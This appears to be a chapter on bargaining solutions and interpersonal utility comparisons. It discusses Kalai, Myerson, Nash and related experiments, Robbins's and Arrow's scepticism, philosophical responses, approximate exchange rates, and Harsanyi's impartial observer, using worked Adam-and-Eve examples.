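Shapley's weights come out of each bargaining problem afresh. In the solutions that Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, studies, the ratio of the players' gains is fixed beforehand and stays the same from one problem to the next. If d is the pair of failure payoffs and p is a pair of positive numbers, the players get

d + t · p,

with t as large as the available options allow. With p = (1, 1), this is the equal-gains solution. With p = (3, 2), it gives location 7 in the Meeting Game, since Adam gets 4 + 3 × 10 and Eve gets 2 + 2 × 10. If we then doubled Eve's utils, we would have to change p to (3, 4) to keep them at the same place. The interpersonal comparison, in other words, is in p, and somebody has to provide it.

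Bargaining in stages gives one reason for wanting fixed proportions. Suppose Adam and Eve first hear only of a café, which is worth 22 to him and 20 to her, a gain of 18 each. They agree to go there, then learn about the ten other locations and bargain again, with the café to fall back on. Location 6 improves on the café by 6 for each of them, and the product of these gains is 36. Location 7 improves on it by 12 for him and 2 for her, and the product is 24. Nash's solution therefore selects location 6, although it would have selected 7 if they had heard of all the locations at once. The equal-gains solution selects 6 either way.

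Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, proves a theorem based on this kind of consistency. He assumes that the players don't pass up an outcome that is better for both, that both gain from the agreement, and that the solution meets a "composition" condition on sequences of bargaining problems. He also assumes "uniformity", which requires the solution to be preserved under enough changes of utility scale to move any failure point to zero. These conditions imply that the solution equalises the players' gains on *some* pair of utility scales.

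None of Myerson's conditions mentions comparing people, yet bargainers who satisfy them behave as if they were comparing gains. This is a stronger result for comparability than Shapley's, because the comparison has to hold across different problems. Like Shapley's, though, it is not a result about welfare. The scales in the theorem are ordinal, so they have to rank each player's outcomes correctly but can stretch some steps between outcomes more than others. The theorem establishes that suitable scales exist, but not what, if anything, they measure. Two people could satisfy the conditions by always splitting gains in a ratio that one of them once imposed on the other.

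Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky had earlier proposed a solution that needs no such ratio. It keeps scale independence but gives up independence of irrelevant alternatives. Each player's best hope is the most that player could gain without leaving the other worse off than without an agreement. The solution gives both players the same fraction of their best hopes and makes that fraction as large as possible.

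In the Meeting Game, if lotteries are allowed, Adam's best hope is a gain of 41.5 and Eve's is 34. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution is roughly an even lottery between locations 6 and 7, which gives each player about 65 per cent of their best hope. Doubling Eve's utils doubles both her gains and her best hope, so the fraction doesn't change. Unlike Nash's solution, this one can change when options that nobody chooses are removed. If locations 9 and 10 close, Adam's best hope falls to 36. Nash's solution is still location 7, but Kalai and Smorodinsky's moves most of the way to location 6.

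Equal fractions can't show which player gained more, even though they may sound like a comparison between people. In the same way, the thermometers marked by each room's own extremes can't show which room warmed up more. Equal fractions may still be a fair way to set people's scales.

### Dividing dollars and poker chips

In *Two-person bargaining* (1974), psychologist Rudy Nydegger and mathematician Guillermo Owen tested scale independence directly. They paid 60 male undergraduates a dollar each to take part, paired them, and offered each pair something to divide if they could agree. Ten pairs took part in each of three versions of the experiment.

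In one version, each pair of students had a dollar to divide, and all ten pairs split it equally. In another, one student in each pair could receive no more than 60 cents. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution predicts that this student will get 37.5 cents and the other 62.5. Nash's solution predicts an equal split despite the limit, and all ten pairs did split the dollar equally.

The remaining ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one student and 1 cent to the other. If utility is proportional to money, this is the plain dollar problem with rescaled payoffs, and any efficient, symmetric and scale-independent solution gives each student 30 chips, worth 60 cents to one and 30 cents to the other. All ten pairs instead gave 20 chips to the student who earned 2 cents per chip and 40 to the partner, so that both got 40 cents. Each pair earned 80 cents in total, but could have earned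 $1.20 by giving every chip to the first student.

Nydegger and Owen infer that people try to compare utilities when they can, but the students visibly compared only cents. They had no way to find out whether 40 cents meant as much to one of them as to the other, and there is no sign in the result that they asked. They may have used equal money as a stand-in for equal benefit, or just thought that equal money was fair.

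### Lottery tickets

The experiment also assumed that utility is proportional to money, which a defender of Nash could reject. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided that assumption by having people bargain over lottery tickets. Each player had a personal prize, and a player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning it. Players who lost the lottery or failed to reach an agreement got nothing. If the prize counts as 1 and nothing as 0, a player's utility from a share of the tickets is the chance of winning, as with the tickets for WIN and LOSE, whatever the player's attitude to money.

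Changing the size of the prizes therefore only rescales the players' utilities, and Nash's solution gives each of them half the tickets every time. Each player bargained four times by teletype, against different anonymous opponents. In two games the prizes were $1 each, and in the other two they were $1.25 and $3.75. In one game of each kind, the player assigned the larger prize in the unequal games could hold at most 60 per cent of the tickets. In eleven pairs both players knew both prizes, and in eight pairs each player knew only their own. The table gives the average lead, in percentage points, of the player with $1.25 (or, when both prizes were $1, the player assigned $1.25 in the unequal games).

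| Prizes | Limit of 60%? | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | no | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | yes | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | no | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | yes | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who knew only their own prizes split the tickets about equally, as scale independence requires. When they knew both prizes, the player with the smaller prize got far more of the tickets, around two-thirds in the game without a limit. Three-quarters would have made their expected winnings equal. The players could not see each other's utility functions for money in either condition, but when they could see each other's prizes, their agreements moved towards equal expected winnings in dollars.

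The result is evidence against scale independence only if each player cares only about their own chance of winning. Someone who dislikes winning $3.75 when the other person can win only $1.25 also cares about how the prizes compare, so their share of the tickets no longer measures their payoff. A defender of the axiom could then say that learning the prizes changed the players' preferences, and that they bargained as Nash predicts given the new ones. But those preferences would include a comparison of the players' dollars, so the defender would keep the axiom by moving the comparison into the payoffs.

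Even the equal split of tickets by players who knew only their own prizes is weaker support for Nash than it looks, because they might have been obeying scale independence or sharing equally the only thing both could count. Roth and Malouf separated these explanations in their 1982 paper, in which 46 pairs bargained over chips. In some games, each chip for player 2 used up two that player 1 could have had, so their numbers of chips, x₁ and x₂, had to satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 150. Scale independence predicts 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. When the players knew only what their own chips were worth, and neither faced a further limit, the average gap between them was about 7 chips if both were paid 1 cent a chip, and about 4 if player 2 was paid 3 cents. They were dividing the chips almost equally, so scale independence failed here as well.

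When both players knew that a chip was worth 1 cent to one of them and 3 cents to the other, the player with the 1-cent chips got about 42 more chips on average. To earn equal money, that player would have needed 50 more in half the games and 60 more in the rest. Of the 41 efficient agreements, 37 split the chips equally, split the money equally, or fell in between. Unlike the students who sat face to face in Nydegger and Owen's experiment, these anonymous bargainers often compromised between equal chips and equal money, neither of which was equality of utility.

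They also accepted unequal shares when equality would have reduced one player's share without increasing the other's. In another game with lottery tickets, one player could have up to 60 per cent and the other up to 30 per cent, and both could have the maximum at once. Kalai's solution with equal proportions gives them 30 per cent each. Only one of the 19 pairs chose that, while 17 took 60 and 30.

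### Grapefruit and avocados

People who have nothing to gain from a division may judge it differently. For *On dividing justly* (1984), Menahem Yaari and Maya Bar-Hillel added a question to the end of the Hebrew University's entrance examination, asking how to divide 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados justly between Jones and Smith, who can't trade afterwards. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados, while Smith's gets 50 from each grapefruit or avocado. Both care only about getting as much of the vitamin as possible.

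Giving Jones 8 grapefruit and Smith everything else provides each with 800 milligrams. Giving Jones all the grapefruit and Smith all the avocados provides 1,200 and 600 milligrams respectively, the largest possible total and the largest possible product. Yaari and Bar-Hillel then reduced how much Smith gets from each fruit, which amounts to rescaling his utility. They also asked other applicants questions in which the same numbers stood for what Jones and Smith would pay for the fruit (in cents per pound) or for how much vitamin each believed it contained.

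| What the numbers stand for | Smith's number per fruit | Respondents | Chose equal numbers | Chose all grapefruit to Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin the body absorbs | 50 | 163 | 82% | 2% |
| Vitamin the body absorbs | 20 | 146 | 82% | 3% |
| Vitamin the body absorbs | 9.1 | 52 | 38% | 12% |
| Willingness to pay | 50 | 122 | 28% | 35% |
| Willingness to pay | 20 | 102 | 6% | 47% |
| Believed vitamin content | 50 | 145 | 51% | 7% |

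The top two rows are hard to reconcile with scale independence. For the two men to get equal vitamins, Jones must receive 8 grapefruit when Smith's number is 50 but only 4 when it is 20, and most people's answers changed accordingly. Nash's solution, with nothing for either man if they fail to agree, is the same in both cases. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives Jones 8 grapefruit in both, a division that 82 per cent of respondents chose in the top row and 7 per cent in the second.

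But the respondents did not apply an equal-gains rule to utility in general. When Smith could absorb very little, most would not take ten grapefruit from Jones to compensate him. When the same numbers described tastes, few compensated Smith for caring less about fruit, even though the question put both men in the same tax bracket, which made a dollar roughly comparable between them. A solution that uses only the utilities treats a man who needs more fruit the same as a man who enjoys it less.

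Yaari and Bar-Hillel found differences even between two questions about needs. They devised a second vitamin problem with exactly the same possible pairs of totals as the first, and 37 per cent of 110 respondents chose equal totals, down from 82. (That version accidentally left out one of the original options, but only 8 per cent had chosen it before.)

The strangest comparisons are in the bottom row of the table. Jones thinks his 8 grapefruit contain 800 milligrams of vitamin, and Smith thinks his 16 pieces of fruit contain 800. Since at least one of them is wrong about the fruit, the two 800s are not amounts of the same thing, but half the applicants treated them as equal shares. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also gave this question to 44 economists and graduate students in economics, who had several weeks to think it over. More than half chose the same division and explained that it gave both men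 the same amount of vitamin.

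## Is a comparison between people a fact, a value judgement or neither?

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought that governments should aim at the greatest total happiness. Binmore opens his essay on comparisons with Bentham's admission that one man's happiness will never be another man's, so that "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Binmore reports that Bentham called adding different people's happiness a "fictitious postulatum", but still defended it because he thought political reasoning could not proceed without it.

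Amounts that belong to different people can still be added if they can be measured on a common scale. The weights of two people in a lift, for example, add up to the load it must carry. Bentham had no such scale for happiness, and in 1932 Robbins argued that nobody could have one.

### Robbins's test

In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), Robbins attacked an argument for redistribution that he thought most English economists accepted as axiomatic. The argument was that the more income people have, the less they value a little more of it, so a rich man values an extra pound less than a poor man does. Moving pounds from rich to poor would therefore raise total satisfaction, as long as production didn't suffer.

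The conclusion compares two people, but the premise only describes each person separately. Suppose that an income of x thousand pounds gives a person a utility of k√x, so that a little more income adds utility at the rate k/(2√x). Adam has 100 thousand and Eve has 25. If k is 1 for both, the rate is 1/20 for him and 1/10 for her, and a transfer from Adam to Eve raises the total. If k is 10 for Adam and 1 for Eve, his rate is 1/2, five times hers, and by the same reasoning we should take money from Eve. Changing k doesn't affect either person's choices, and each still values extra income less as income rises.

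Robbins argued that no test can show how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. If two observers disagree about whether Adam prefers one thing to another, they can ask him, or offer him both and see which he chooses. If they disagree about how his satisfaction from £1,000 compares with Eve's from £2,000, asking won't settle it, because Adam and Eve may each claim to get more. A blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction, and neither Adam nor Eve can look into the other's mind. Robbins concluded that the comparison is "essentially normative" and has no place in pure science.

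He knew that people compare satisfactions every day. But they do it differently at different times and places, which he took as a sign that they are following conventions. Western democracies assume, for purposes of taxation, that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes. If someone from another civilisation told us that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from an income as members of a lower caste, we could laugh at him or call his view hateful, but we could not refute him. (Robbins adds in a footnote that being told he is as capable of satisfaction as his neighbour, and no more, fills him with "unutterable fury". He was willing to accept that the assumption is convenient.)

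### Impossible, or only unscientific?

Later economists often reduced this to the claim that comparisons are impossible or meaningless. Robbins gave them some excuse by writing that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of different people". But in a comment published in 1938, he called himself a provisional utilitarian and said he usually found political calculations morally revolting if they failed to treat people as equals. Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes the comment at length to correct the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who had credited Robbins with persuading the whole profession that comparisons are meaningless.

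Robbins made a much milder proposal in 1938. An economist who claims that a tax raises social welfare should say that it does so on the condition that people have equal capacity for satisfaction. Robbins thought that economists should make this assumption and work out its consequences, as long as they recognised that its justification is "more ethical than scientific".

The status of the assumption is still unclear. The 1932 book describes it as something that observation and introspection could never verify, "whether [it is] true or false". If it is true or false, there is a fact about Adam and Eve that we can't verify. Elsewhere the book calls the comparison normative, which suggests there is no such fact. But being impossible to check doesn't make a claim a value judgement. Nobody will ever know how many hairs Julius Caesar had when he died, but a claim about the number isn't a value judgement.

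Two more of Robbins's remarks count against the normative reading. He says that even if we could compare satisfactions and showed that a policy increased their total, it would not follow that we ought to adopt it. If so, the comparison is separate from the judgement about what to do. He also writes that in our hearts we don't believe people are equally capable of satisfaction. That belief is a comparison between people, and he treats it as something that can be right or wrong.

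His argument shows that an economist who uses an exchange rate between people should state where the rate came from, but it doesn't show that the rate came from ethics.

### Arrow's exclusion

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow took the stricter view that interpersonal comparisons have no meaning, and asked what a society could do without them. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) presents his impossibility theorem as a result about lack of information. No satisfactory rule can rank a society's options by people's utilities if it may use only each person's own ranking.

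Suppose option X gives Adam a utility of 2 and Eve a utility of 1, and option Y gives Adam 1 and Eve 2. The rule must rank every pair of options using only the two people's utilities, and it must rank one option above another if it is better for both people. The ranking must also stay the same when we put either person's utilities on another scale.

Suppose the rule ranks X above Y. Let P give Adam 51 and Eve 0, and let Q give Adam 50 and Eve 100. If we add 49 to Adam's original numbers, and multiply Eve's by 100 and then subtract 100, X turns into P and Y turns into Q, so the rule must rank P above Q. The same argument works for any pair of options on which Adam and Eve disagree, so Adam always gets his way. If the rule instead ranks Y above X, Eve always gets her way.

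A tie between X and Y doesn't help. We could rewrite the scales so that X becomes 4 for Adam and 1.5 for Eve while Y's numbers stay the same. A new option with those numbers on the original scales would then have to tie with Y, and therefore with X, although it is better than X for both people.

Arrow allowed any change to the utility numbers that preserved each person's ranking of the options. The demonstration above changed only the zero and unit, so it also applies to von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility holds in general even when utilities measure strength of preference, if they can't be compared between people.

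Economists in the 1930s found that their favourite theorems needed only rankings, and it became fashionable to dismiss strength of preference as meaningless. Binmore, replying to Robbins, suspects that this appealed partly because it made comparisons between people meaningless too. Von Neumann has since given strength of preference a respectable meaning, so that argument no longer works. However, Robbins's question about the two incomes never depended on it. Binmore accepts that a sound scale for each person doesn't tell us how to convert between the scales, as with his two thermometers.

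Arrow's theorem shows what we lose by excluding comparisons between people, but it does not show that such comparisons are facts. There are also ways to avoid its impossibility result without them. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points according to its place in each person's ranking and does not compare people's satisfaction. However, the order of two options can then depend on how people rank a third. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, concludes that we should accept only a revised form of the claim that social choice needs comparisons.

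### Ant bites and boiling water

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng gives a case that is meant to be beyond dispute, in which you could either get a harmless ant bite or be thrown into a pool of boiling water. Ng thinks most people will agree that you prefer the bite to the boiling water at least a hundred times more strongly than he prefers no bite to a bite. Close cases may be hard to judge in practice, but that does not make comparison impossible in principle.

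Robbins had already conceded that people make comparisons, so our finding this one obvious doesn't refute him. But his evidence that comparisons are conventional was that people disagree about them, and almost no one disagrees about this one. Someone who held that Ng's ant bite was worse than your scalding would also have to explain why you would scream, struggle and give up nearly anything to escape, while Ng would just scratch.

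Inferring pain from screams assumes that you and Ng are alike. Harsanyi made this assumption explicit, arguing that if two people behave alike in every respect we can observe, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference between them. By this principle, we have no reason to believe that the man from the higher caste has a tenfold capacity for satisfaction unless it shows up in something we can observe. We can't disprove it, just as we can't disprove that everyone else is an unconscious automaton, but scientists routinely reject hypotheses that they have no reason to accept.

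The principle is less convincing when people behave differently, which is when we need it most. Suppose Adam pulls his hand out of hot water at 44 degrees and Eve pulls hers out at 47. She may feel less pain than he does at any given temperature, or she may feel the same pain and tolerate it better. Both explanations are consistent with people being generally alike, and we can't use that likeness to work out how large an allowance to make for the difference we observed.

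Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, starts from comparisons people make within their own lives. Someone may say that she enjoys playing the piano more now than she did as a teenager, or save money because she believes it will do more for her at seventy than it would today. Education and therapy can change a person's tastes and moods so much that Pivato likens deciding whether to undergo them to choosing between two different people. He thinks it plausible that, if we can make such comparisons between our own past and future selves, we can also make some that involve other minds.

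A sceptic can answer that the pianist remembers being a teenager, whereas Adam doesn't remember being Eve. This difference is real, but it helps the sceptic less with the future self, whom nobody remembers. Pivato's argument still makes scepticism harder to defend, because anyone who holds that a difference in tastes rules out comparison must apply this to saving for old age too.

### Reading other people's minds

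The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned the other half of Robbins's contrast, the claim that we can find out what Adam prefers simply by observing him. Suppose Eve takes an umbrella on a cloudy day. We conclude that she expects rain and wants to stay dry, but she might have done the same if she wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract water. We never consider the second explanation because we assume that Eve believes and wants roughly what we would in her place. Davidson argued in 1986 that nobody can interpret another person without such an assumption. We therefore use our own beliefs and values as a standard whenever we attribute a preference to Eve.

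If Davidson is right, judgements about what Eve prefers also depend on assuming that she resembles us, so Robbins can't accept them as scientific and reject comparisons merely because they depend on that assumption. But the assumption may be enough to establish what Eve believes and prefers but not how many of Adam's utils one of hers is worth. To get an exchange rate from Davidson's argument, we would also have to assume that she resembles us in how *intensely* she cares, and we can interpret her choices without assuming that.

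The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in the 1990s that we compare people by mental simulation. To judge how much Eve would mind losing her job, Adam imagines having her circumstances, hopes and worries, and notices how he reacts. He does the same for Seth, then notes which imagined loss felt worse. Both reactions are Adam's, so he can compare them as he would any two of his own feelings.

The result is accurate only if Adam imagines the right circumstances and his mind reacts as Eve's and Seth's would. He can test part of this by predicting what each of them will do. But Eve would act the same way if all her feelings were twice as strong as he imagines, so his predictions can test whether he has the proportions between her feelings right, but not their overall strength.

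Goldman's answer draws on his general theory of knowledge, which holds that a belief can count as knowledge if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't prove that the process is reliable. People can know things by sight, for example, without being able to prove that their eyes can be trusted. If human minds work alike, which their common biology gives some reason to expect, then many of our comparisons are true and we know they are. But if people differ greatly in how intensely they feel, we are often wrong. On this view comparisons are factual, though we can't verify them in the way Robbins demanded.

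### Soup for lunch

Comparisons look most like ordinary factual claims when the people know each other well. In *Remarks on interpersonal utility theory* (1974), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey describes a brother and sister, also called Adam and Eve, whose parents have to open a can of either clam chowder or tomato soup for lunch. Adam loves clams and finds tomatoes repulsive. Eve is moderately fond of tomato soup and indifferent to chowder. They agree to have the chowder, both convinced that his preference is stronger than hers.

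Jeffrey thinks they are right. He tells his readers that they are in no position to have an opinion, because they weren't there and don't know the children. Adam might have been pretending to hate tomatoes to frustrate his sister, but his parents and Eve can vouch that he wasn't.

If Adam had been pretending, we would say that the children were mistaken about how much he minded, not that they had adopted the wrong values. So their comparison depends on evidence, and better evidence could overturn it.

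It is less clear what their agreement proves. The choice of chowder proves very little, since Eve might have given way because it was Adam's turn, he sulks for longer, or she is generous. Her admission that he minds more is better evidence, because by making it she gives up the soup she wanted. Even so, both could be wrong. A sister who has always heard that boys feel things more deeply may sincerely underrate her own disappointment.

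Comparisons can also be checked, as Jeffrey suggested in *On interpersonal utility theory*, against each other and against judgements about which compromises are even-handed. Suppose the children agree that Adam cares more about the soup than Eve does, and that Eve cares more about the soup than Adam does about where he sits. It follows that Adam cares more about the soup than about his seat, and his choices among gambles will show whether that is true. If it isn't, one of their comparisons was wrong. This is a partial answer to Robbins, because a set of comparisons can fail a test that uses only each person's own choices. Even if the comparisons pass, though, many exchange rates may be consistent with everything the children have agreed on.

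### Is there anything to be right about?

List approaches this last problem through the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody else knows. When a rabbit runs past, they say "gavagai". The word may mean "rabbit", but it may also mean something like "a collection of rabbit parts that belong together". If the linguist adjusts how other words are translated, both translations fit everything the speakers say and do, so the evidence *underdetermines* the translation. Quine also held that nothing beyond the evidence makes one translation correct, so the translation is *indeterminate*.

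List considers several accounts of what could count as evidence for interpersonal comparisons, and shows that even the strongest leaves the comparisons underdetermined. They are also indeterminate if we add, as Quine did, that there is no further truth of the matter, but that is a separate philosophical claim, which evidence about choices cannot establish. List sees two non-arbitrary ways to fix the comparison, although neither is purely empirical. We can give certain states of affairs a normative significance, for instance by deciding that two people count as equally well off in them, or we can posit a fixed connection between utility and something observable. He concludes that comparisons may lack empirical meaning without being impossible in principle.

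Whether to follow Quine here depends on what utility measures. If Eve's utils only summarise her choices, then once we know her choices there is no further fact for a comparison to describe, and indeterminacy is the natural conclusion. If they measure how good or bad her life feels to her, it is very hard to believe that there is no truth about whether her scalding was worse than Adam's ant bite, even if nobody can measure the difference.

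We make a value judgement when we choose between these meanings. Pivato imagines a contented slave and a spoiled, self-pitying millionaire. The slave may well be happier, but many people would deny that he is better off. People can agree about how each man feels and still disagree about whether feelings are what counts. An objective list of health, wealth, freedom and so on makes it easier to compare people item by item, but somebody has to decide how much each item counts, and whether it counts equally for two people with very different aims.

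The economist Peter Hammond holds that comparisons express ethical judgements about how to treat people. If a planner would take up to three pounds from Adam to give one to Eve, then a pound for Eve is worth three for Adam. That ratio comes from the planner's decision and requires no hidden fact about Adam's and Eve's minds. This view also gives us a better reply to the man from the higher caste who claims ten times the capacity for satisfaction. His claim becomes a demand for ten times the consideration, which we can reject on moral grounds.

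On Hammond's account, a comparison can't be a reason for the decision. A nurse with one dose of morphine and two patients may already be sure that it should go to whoever is in more pain. She has made her ethical judgement but still doesn't know what to do, because she lacks information about the patients. The account fits taxation much better, because a government can't find out how intensely millions of people enjoy their incomes, and treating them as equally capable of enjoyment is largely a decision about what it owes them.

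Ng appeals to common sense about boiling water, but to get an exact unit he also relies on an ethical principle. Following Edgeworth, he counts happiness in just-perceivable increments. His principle is that a change is good for society if it makes half the people perceivably better off and nobody in the other half perceivably worse off. In the limiting case, where half the people gain an increment too small to notice and the other half lose one, society is neither better nor worse off.

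With four people, we can first raise 1 and 2 by such an increment and lower 3 and 4, then raise 1 and 3 and lower 2 and 4. Person 1 has then gained two increments, person 4 has lost two, the others are back where they started, and social welfare hasn't changed. The same steps work for any two people, so everybody's increments must count equally. But this shows only that we must treat the increments as equal if we accept the principle, because person 1's barely noticeable pleasure might still be far more intense than person 4's.

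### Rough exchange rates

In 1970, Sen questioned whether a comparison has to be exact to be useful, as much of the dispute assumes. He asked whether the emperor Nero gained more when Rome burned than all the other Romans lost. Suppose Nero gained 1,000 utils and a million Romans lost 10 each. Their total loss is larger than his gain unless a Roman's util is worth, on average, less than a ten-thousandth of one of Nero's. We can rule that out without knowing exactly how their utils compare.

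Sen's method, as Pivato describes it, is to allow a whole range of weights and accept a verdict only if every weight in the range supports it. Pivato (2011), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparison of welfare gains*, applies the same idea to changes. A move from y₁ to y₂ is at most as large a gain as a move from x₁ to x₂ if

v(x₂) − v(x₁) ≥ v(y₂) − v(y₁)

for *every* utility function v that we regard as admissible.

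Rough judgements like the one about soup can supply the range. Let r be the number of Adam's utils that one of Eve's is worth. Suppose the difference between the soups is 6 utils for Adam and 3 for Eve. If Adam minds more, then 6 is greater than 3r, so r is below 2. Suppose the children also disagree about going swimming, which matters 6 utils to Eve and 3 to Adam, and they agree that Eve minds more. Then 6r is greater than 3, so r is above 1/2. The table shows what this range settles.

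| Adam's change | Eve's change | Total in Adam's utils if r is 1/2 | Total if r is 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gains 5 | loses 2 | 4 | 1 | better |
| gains 3 | loses 2 | 2 | −1 | unsettled |
| loses 2 | gains 3 | −0.5 | 4 | unsettled |
| gains 1 | loses 3 | −0.5 | −5 | worse |

A comparison can be unsettled without the options being equally good. If they were equally good, raising Adam's gain from 3 to 3.5 would make the change an improvement. But the totals would then be 2.5 and −0.5, which still have opposite signs, so the comparison would remain unsettled.

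Applying the method to whole packages of changes is safer than applying it to one change at a time. The second and third rows are each unsettled, but together they leave both Adam and Eve with a gain of 1, which is better at any exchange rate. A planner who rejected every unsettled change as it came up would turn down both and deprive the children of an improvement that neither of them would oppose.

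A limited range also blocks the argument that made Adam a dictator, which required multiplying Eve's utils by 100 while leaving Adam's unit unchanged. That would take r far outside the range. But using a range means giving up Arrow's requirement that the rule rank every pair of options. With no limits on r, the method supports only changes that harm nobody. As the range narrows to a single value, the method becomes ordinary utilitarianism.

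Pivato argues that many public decisions need no more precision than this, such as whether to move wealth from the fabulously rich to the desperately poor, or to spend public money on disaster relief. Robbins could still ask how we know that r is between 1/2 and 2, since the limits rest on the same kind of judgement that he thought untestable. The limits are also more precise than those judgements, because nobody can tell how much Eve minds finely enough to allow 1.99 and exclude 2.01. But someone who rejects all such limits has to accept that, for all anyone can tell, Nero may have been right to enjoy the fire.

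The same range gives some meaning to the claim that a player is impartial, which Adam's choices alone could not. An impartial Adam would count each of Eve's utils as worth r of his own, so his weight on her payoff would be between 1/2 and 2. If his actual weight is 0.3, he favours himself, and if it is 3, he favours Eve. If it is 0.8, we can't tell from a rough comparison which of them he favours.

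## Can Harsanyi's impartial observer supply a common scale?

A range of exchange rates leaves many choices unsettled, so a utilitarian who wants to add Adam's gains to Eve's in every case needs a single rate. In the 1950s Harsanyi gave two arguments that the theory of rational choice under risk leads to utilitarianism. One, his aggregation theorem, is about an observer who ranks outcomes for society and respects unanimous preferences. The other is about an impartial observer, who chooses between societies without knowing which of their members he or she will be. Only the impartial observer has to compare one person's life with another's.

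### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, starts from three assumptions. For a society of two, they are:

- Adam and Eve each choose consistently among gambles, so each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.
- So does an observer, who ranks outcomes and gambles from a social point of view.
- If Adam and Eve are both indifferent between two gambles, the observer is too.

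The last assumption is a weak form of the Pareto principle. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* gives a stronger form, in which the observer also prefers any gamble that is better for somebody and worse for nobody. Both forms exclude any interests of a state or a culture beyond those of the people in it.

It follows that, apart from a constant, the observer's utility is a weighted sum:

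W = a · u_A + b · u_E.

To see why, suppose we know how the observer values three outcomes and want to work out the value of a fourth, X.

| Outcome | Adam's utility | Eve's utility | Observer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| E | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| X | 5 | 4 | ? |

A lottery with a 50 per cent chance of A, a 40 per cent chance of E and a 10 per cent chance of N gives Adam 5 on average and Eve 4. Adam and Eve are both indifferent between this lottery and X, so the observer must be too. The lottery is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 23 to the observer, so X is also worth 23, which equals 3 × 5 + 2 × 4. The same reasoning gives W = 3u_A + 2u_E for every outcome that some lottery over N, A and E can match. For other outcomes, we first mix them with known outcomes until such a lottery matches the mixture. Segal and Sobel's argument about altruism works the same way,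 with Adam's preferences in place of the observer's.

The weights of 3 and 2 come from the observer's values of 30 and 20, which the assumptions do not determine. The stronger Pareto principle requires both weights to be positive, but weights of 1 and 100 would also satisfy it. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, an online post, compares the result to an election in which everyone gets a vote but some people's votes count for more.

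We cannot tell from the observer's weights whose gain is larger, just as we cannot tell from Adam's weight on Eve's payoff. An observer who gives Adam's utils a weight of 3 and Eve's a weight of 2 may be impartial and think that one of Eve's utils is two-thirds as large a gain as one of Adam's, or may think their utils are equal gains and favour Adam.

We can also make the weights equal by rescaling, multiplying Adam's utilities by 3 and Eve's by 2. The observer then maximises the sum. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the sum correctly describes the observer's ranking only on suitably chosen scales. She accepts that Harsanyi has established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism. Later theorists obtained equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which swapping two people's utilities makes no difference to society.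 But swapping Adam's 5 with Eve's 4 is meaningful only if their utilities are already on a common scale.

The assumption that a social observer should maximise expected utility is also controversial, and the economist Peter Diamond questioned it in 1967. Suppose the observer has one dose of a medicine and is indifferent between giving it to Adam and giving it to Eve. An observer who maximises expected utility must then be indifferent between either of these and tossing a coin to decide, although many people think the coin is fairer.

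### Being Eve with tomato soup

The economist William Vickrey proposed an early version of the impartial observer in 1945. His observer compares income distributions and has an equal chance of receiving each person's income, but keeps his or her own tastes. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, finds this of little ethical interest because Vickrey's formula is the same for all observers only if they share the same attitude to risk, and because observers who judge everybody's situation by their own tastes are not really taking anyone else's point of view.

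In 1955 Harsanyi added that the observer must have an equal chance of having each person's tastes. Such an observer needs *extended preferences*, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. (Binmore calls them empathetic preferences.) These preferences can be very hard to form. In an example of Sen's, the observer has to decide whether it is worse to be a devout Muslim who has eaten pork or a devout Hindu who has eaten beef, while sharing each believer's horror.

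Harsanyi restricts these preferences by a *principle of acceptance*, which requires the observer to rank two situations for the same person as that person would. If Adam prefers chowder to tomato soup, the observer must prefer being Adam with chowder to being Adam with tomato soup, even if the observer hates clams. The principle must also apply to gambles for the observer's choices to yield an exchange rate between von Neumann–Morgenstern utils.

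Suppose Seth is the observer in Jeffrey's example of the children and their soup. As before, the difference between the soups is 6 utils for Adam, who prefers chowder, and 3 for Eve, who prefers tomato. We set Seth's utility at 6 for being Adam with chowder and 0 for being Adam with tomato soup, so that his utils match Adam's. We then offer him lotteries over who he will be.

Suppose Seth values being Eve with chowder the same as a lottery with a one-in-six chance of being Adam with chowder and a five-in-six chance of being Adam with tomato soup. Being Eve with chowder then has a value of 1. Suppose he values being Eve with tomato soup the same as the lottery with those chances reversed, which gives it a value of 5. The choice of soup therefore makes a difference of 4 to Seth if he is Eve. The same choice makes a difference of 3 utils on Eve's own scale, so Seth counts each of her utils as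 4/3 of one of Adam's.

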